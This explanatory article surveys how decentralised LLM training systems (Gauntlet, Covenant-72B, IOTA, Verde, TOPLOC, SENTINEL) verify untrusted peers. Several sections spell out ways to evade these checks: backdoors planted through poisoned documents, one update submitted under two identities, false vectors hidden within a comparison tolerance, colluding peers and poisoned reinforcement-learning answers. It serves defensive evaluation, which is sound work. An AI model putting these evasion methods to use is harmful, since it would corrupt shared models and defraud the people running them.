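An update to a 72-billion-weight model takes up 288 GB at four bytes per weight, too much to send over an ordinary internet connection every 20 minutes. Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a compressed relative of DiLoCo that Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) present in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. Each peer sends only the largest entries of its update, rounds them to two bits, and saves the rest for later. With $\Delta$ as the change from local training and $e$ as what the peer has saved, it computes

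$$\hat\Delta = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(\beta e + \Delta)\big), \qquad e \leftarrow \beta e + \Delta - \hat\Delta,$$

where $Q$ does the rounding and $\beta = 0.95$ makes old leftovers fade.

Ignoring rounding, suppose a peer may send one entry per round. If its first change is (5, 3, 1), it sends the 5 and saves (0, 3, 1). If its next change is (1, 2, 1), it adds 0.95 times the saved values, which gives (1, 4.85, 1.95), and sends 4.85 for the second entry.

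Covenant-72B's peers sent 64 of every 4,096 entries in an update, using 12 bits for each sent entry's position and two for its value. This reduced each group of 4,096 entries from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold compression that cut the update to about 2 GB.

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a model with 512 million weights and eight workers. A lower loss is better.

| Method | Entries sent | Size of one update | Exchanges | Final loss |
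|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, exchange after every step | 100% | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |

Compression reduces accuracy only slightly, but it makes some of the simplest robust aggregation rules unusable. If 20 peers each chose 1.6% of the entries independently, 86% of the entries that anyone sent would each come from only one peer. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean would erase all of these, as they do with rare words. Honest peers' choices probably overlap more than independent choices would, however.

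### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant-72B relied on Gauntlet, a system that scores peers, pays them and decides whose updates enter the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency.

At the end of each round, peers have a short window to upload their updates to cloud storage. The validator first runs checks that need little computation on many peers, and penalises updates that are missing, mistimed or in the wrong format. Each peer also sends two weights from every block of its model, which the validator compares with its own copy. In the first Gauntlet run, each round moved every weight up or down by exactly the step size, so the validator could estimate how many rounds behind a peer was by dividing the average difference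 by the step size. A peer may be at most three rounds behind.

The validator then measures how much a peer's update $\Delta_p$ helps the model. It computes the loss on some random text $D$ before and after applying a small part of the update:

$$s_p(D) = L(w, D) - L(w - b\,\Delta_p, D).$$

If the loss falls from 3.200 to 3.198, the score is 0.002. The factor $b$ is smaller than the real step size because a single peer's update is noisier than the average.

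These scores vary widely from round to round, and the validator has time to test only a few peers in each. It therefore uses the scores only to rank the peers it tested together, and passes the ranking to OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A peer's rating rises when it ranks above others.

A copied update would also lower the loss, so the validator has to check that the peer did the work. It assigns each peer its own portion of text and calculates $s_p$ on that portion and on other text. An update should help more on the text it was trained on. The validator keeps a running average of the signs,

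$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(s_p(D_{\text{assigned}}) - s_p(D_{\text{random}})\big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how slowly old results fade. An honest peer's average becomes positive. A copier's update helps no more on the copier's own portion than elsewhere, so its signs cancel and its average stays near zero. Each failed cheap check also multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it to 24%.

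A peer's final score is its rating multiplied by $\mu_p$. In the first run, the 15 highest scorers each got a weight of 1/15 and everyone else got zero. Each peer scaled the updates to equal length before they were averaged.

Each peer's pay is proportional to the square of its lead over the lowest score. Three peers with leads of 1, 2 and 3 receive 7%, 29% and 64% of the money. The squaring is meant to stop people from splitting their machines among several identities. If someone with a lead of 2 splits their machines between two identities with leads of 1 each, their combined pay falls from 4 units to 2.

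### What Gauntlet can miss

Squaring doesn't deter an attacker whose copies score as well as the original. The assigned portions catch a plain duplicate, because an update trained on one identity's text gives no particular benefit on the other's. But an attacker could train one update on both portions and submit it under both identities. Both would pass, and each would be ranked as if it had processed twice as much text.

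A backdoor is even harder to catch. A peer can complete its assigned training and also train on some poisoned documents. Its update lowers the loss on ordinary text, so the peer would still be paid under Gauntlet. Giving all updates equal length limits how far the peer can push the model in one round, but a peer that scores well can push it again in the next.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go undetected and that a bad update can enter the average before its sender's score falls. Peers must also trust the validator. In the first version, the validator with the largest deposit of Bittensor's currency supplied both the official copy of the model and the list of accepted peers, much as a server would.

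### The 1.2-billion-weight run

The first Gauntlet run trained a model with 1.2 billion weights for 20,000 rounds, and the validators tested five peers per round. For comparison, the team trained a model conventionally for the same number of steps, with 15 workers. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. On PIQA, which covers everyday physical reasoning, the Gauntlet model scored 71.4% and the conventional one 71.9%. On easy science questions, the Gauntlet model scored 59.2% and the conventional one 58.9%.

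The open model may have used more text to reach this result. Peers could process as much as they liked, and the team estimates the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model. The open run learned faster per round for much of the first half of training, which suggests that the payments encouraged extra work.

Lidin and colleagues also simulated two unusual peers, neither of which tried to deceive the validator. The rating rose for the peer that trained on twice the normal amount of text and dropped for the one that fell three rounds behind. The team reports that scaling updates to equal length greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine peers, but gives no measurements.

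### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run 60 times as large, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 different peers contributed, and they could join or leave at any time. Communication took about 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time training. The validator used Gauntlet's checks and scaled the updates relative to their median length.

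The team doesn't report how many peers it rejected. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates entered the model. The difference of 7.5 may include spare peers that the operators kept beyond the 20 places, so it is only an upper limit on the average number of rejections. About three places were empty in the average round even though spares were usually available, so some updates probably failed the checks. These updates may have come from cheats, faulty machines or slow connections.

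The next table compares the model with INTELLECT-1 and two conventionally trained models, K2 and Meta's Llama 2. Scores are percentages.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 (70B) | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (hard science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
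| ARC-Easy (easier science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| OpenBookQA (applied science facts) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama 2 on two. That is a strong result for a model trained by strangers, although Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. Differences in training text also affect the comparison. Covenant-72B's last training phase used selected data that included instructions, code and mathematics, which may have helped it on exam questions.

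The scores are weak evidence of security, because a model with a backdoor could have earned the same ones. Late in the run, the loss stopped improving until the team reduced the step size for the averaged update. There is no evidence that bad updates caused this plateau, but ruling them out would require a matching run by trusted peers.

In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor in a dispute over who controlled the network. Its founder accused a Bittensor co-founder of exercising far more control than the network's public image suggested, including by suspending payments to the company's projects. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a German trade-press report, found no independent confirmation of the accusations. Even so, defences against dishonest peers do not constrain whoever controls the payments.

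Covenant-72B's claim to be the largest run of its kind is also disputed. 0G Labs (2026), a competitor, says in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-weight model over ordinary connections in July 2025. That claim doesn't establish that strangers could take part in the training.

### Repeating a sample of the work

A validator can check an update by repeating some of the training and comparing the results, rather than by judging the update's effect. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bittensor project in which a validator follows a randomly chosen peer and reruns its calculations. Peers don't know when a validator is checking them, and they earn a fixed amount for each piece of work that passes.

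Random checks work best against people who cheat for money. Suppose faking a unit of work saves \$10 and the validator checks 2% of units. Cheating pays unless the penalty exceeds \$490. A stranger can abandon an identity, so the penalty has to come from a deposit or from earnings the operator has not yet paid out. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor may accept the loss, and a single false unit has a 98% chance of escaping the check.

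The comparison also needs some tolerance, because different chips round numbers differently. IOTA's validators measure agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two results. If they accepted a cosine of 0.99, a peer could add a false vector at right angles to the honest one and 14% as long.

### Settling disputes with a referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a tolerance when comparing results. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If they return different models, a referee with little computing power identifies which provider is wrong.

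Suppose two providers each train for 8,000 steps and save a checkpoint every 400. For each checkpoint, they send the referee a hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes. If the hashes first differ at step 2,400, both providers rerun steps 2,000 to 2,400 and save every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20-step interval in which the new hashes first differ, saving after every step. This repeats 420 steps, about 5% of the job, and shows the referee the exact step at which the two runs diverged.

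The referee next compares hashes of the individual operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications, and recomputes only the first operation on which the providers disagree. The client gets the correct model as long as at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote would require most providers to be honest.

This requires honest providers to get results that match to the last bit, which ordinary software does not ensure. If each sum is rounded to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that performs such sums in the same order on every chip. It made training a model with about a billion weights roughly 60% slower. Doing the job twice also doubles the computation, though a cryptographic proof would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself.

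Verde catches any departure from the agreed program, including a backdoor that a provider adds during the calculation. If the client also fixes the random numbers, this blocks the method used to plant one of the undetectable backdoors described earlier. But Verde doesn't catch poisoned text in the agreed dataset, because honest providers train on it too. Unlike Gauntlet, it also doesn't let peers improve on the instructions, because it can't distinguish an improvement from any other departure.

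### Checking text for reinforcement learning

Strangers can contribute to a model without training it. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) had them produce answers to mathematics and coding problems for a 32-billion-weight model. Trusted machines collected the answers that passed a set of checks and trained the model on them, so they had no gradients from strangers to score.

A peer might save money by answering with a smaller model. To prevent this, a method called TOPLOC has each peer commit to a compact record of the model's internal values, taken every 32 tokens. A validator runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the resulting values with the record. It can process the whole answer at once instead of generating it token by token, so checking is up to 100 times faster than answering. Making the records slowed peers by about 1%. In tests reported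 in *TOPLOC* (2025), the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

A peer could write an answer with a small model, then run it through the large one to produce a valid record of internal values. The validator therefore also checks how likely the large model was to choose each word. Answers from a small model contain unusually many words to which the large one assigns a very low probability. The validator also rejects answers that stop at an implausible point. A formula assigns the questions so that peers can't pick easy ones.

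A peer could still generate several genuine answers and submit the one it prefers, and that answer would probably pass. The checks on reported rewards only test whether each reward lies within a permitted range, so catching a false reward inside that range requires scoring the answer again.

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested attacks on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question, in a setting where every peer trains on the shared answers. Malicious answers alone corrupted other peers' models in as few as 20 training steps. Checking word probabilities or having another language model judge the answers stopped up to 100% of the poisoning attacks. Neither defense stopped attackers from wasting peers' time with extremely long answers, because some honest answers are also long.

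### Models split between strangers

Each peer in Gauntlet holds the whole model, so anyone with only a single ordinary graphics card cannot take part. IOTA instead divides the layers among peers. Each peer receives intermediate results, called activations, from the previous layers, processes them and passes on its own results. Gradients travel back along the same path. A false activation corrupts every later result, and honest peers further along may appear to be at fault.

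IOTA's peers also average the weights of the layers they share. The weights are split into pieces, and two peers average each piece so the results can be compared. With 50 peers there are 1,225 pieces, one for every possible pair. A single peer that reports false averages would disagree with all 49 of its partners, while ten colluding peers form 45 pairs and could agree on false values for 3.7% of the weights. Quinque and colleagues argue that collusion fails because peers see only their own assignments, but colluding peers could tell each other theirs.

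Another proposed method, CLASP, sends examples along random paths and looks for peers whose paths have unusually high losses. It has been tried only in a toy model that assumed an attacker raises the loss by 10%, and the first release left it out. An attacker who leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged would not stand out.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps running averages of the activations and gradients it receives, and flags a peer whose values differ too much from those averages. It then signals later verifiers to ignore that batch, so that they don't flag honest peers. A peer is banned after five moderate violations or one extreme one, and 100 clean steps in a row remove one violation from its count.

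The method needs an honest majority at every stage, honest peers at the first and last stages, and an initial period with no attackers. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested it with up to 176 workers in more than 75 attack set-ups. It reliably caught the most damaging attacks but sometimes missed weak ones, which they argue barely slow training. That is reassuring about general damage, but not about backdoors, which don't have to slow training at all. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) shows that a participant holding only one middle stage of a language model can attempt to plant a backdoor.

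### Which checks have faced an attacker

A live run shows that a system works with the people who happened to join, but finding out which attacks it can stop requires attacking it deliberately. Most published attacks were designed to cause general damage or to free-ride.

| Check | Deliberate attacks tried | Would it catch a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | None reported in either run | Not if the peer also does its assigned training |
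| IOTA's reruns and paired averaging | Ten liars among 50 peers, in a demonstration of the averaging | Only if a rerun covers the false work and the change exceeds the tolerance |
| Verde | The guarantee rests on a proof | Yes, unless it comes from the agreed data or every provider colludes |
| TOPLOC | Changed models, prompts and precision | It catches answers from an altered model, but not a biased choice of genuine ones |
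| SENTINEL | More than 75 set-ups that disrupt training | Uncertain, since small changes can pass |

*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) proposes a watermark that lets data owners test whether someone trained a model on their text. This can expose unauthorised use of data, but it doesn't show whether a peer did its work or sent a false update.

An operator can get better evidence of what its checks miss, without endangering the model, by enrolling some attackers of its own under ordinary identities. The validator scores their updates as usual, but the operator leaves them out of the average. The operator then counts the rounds in which the attackers' copied or backdoored updates would have been accepted and paid for.
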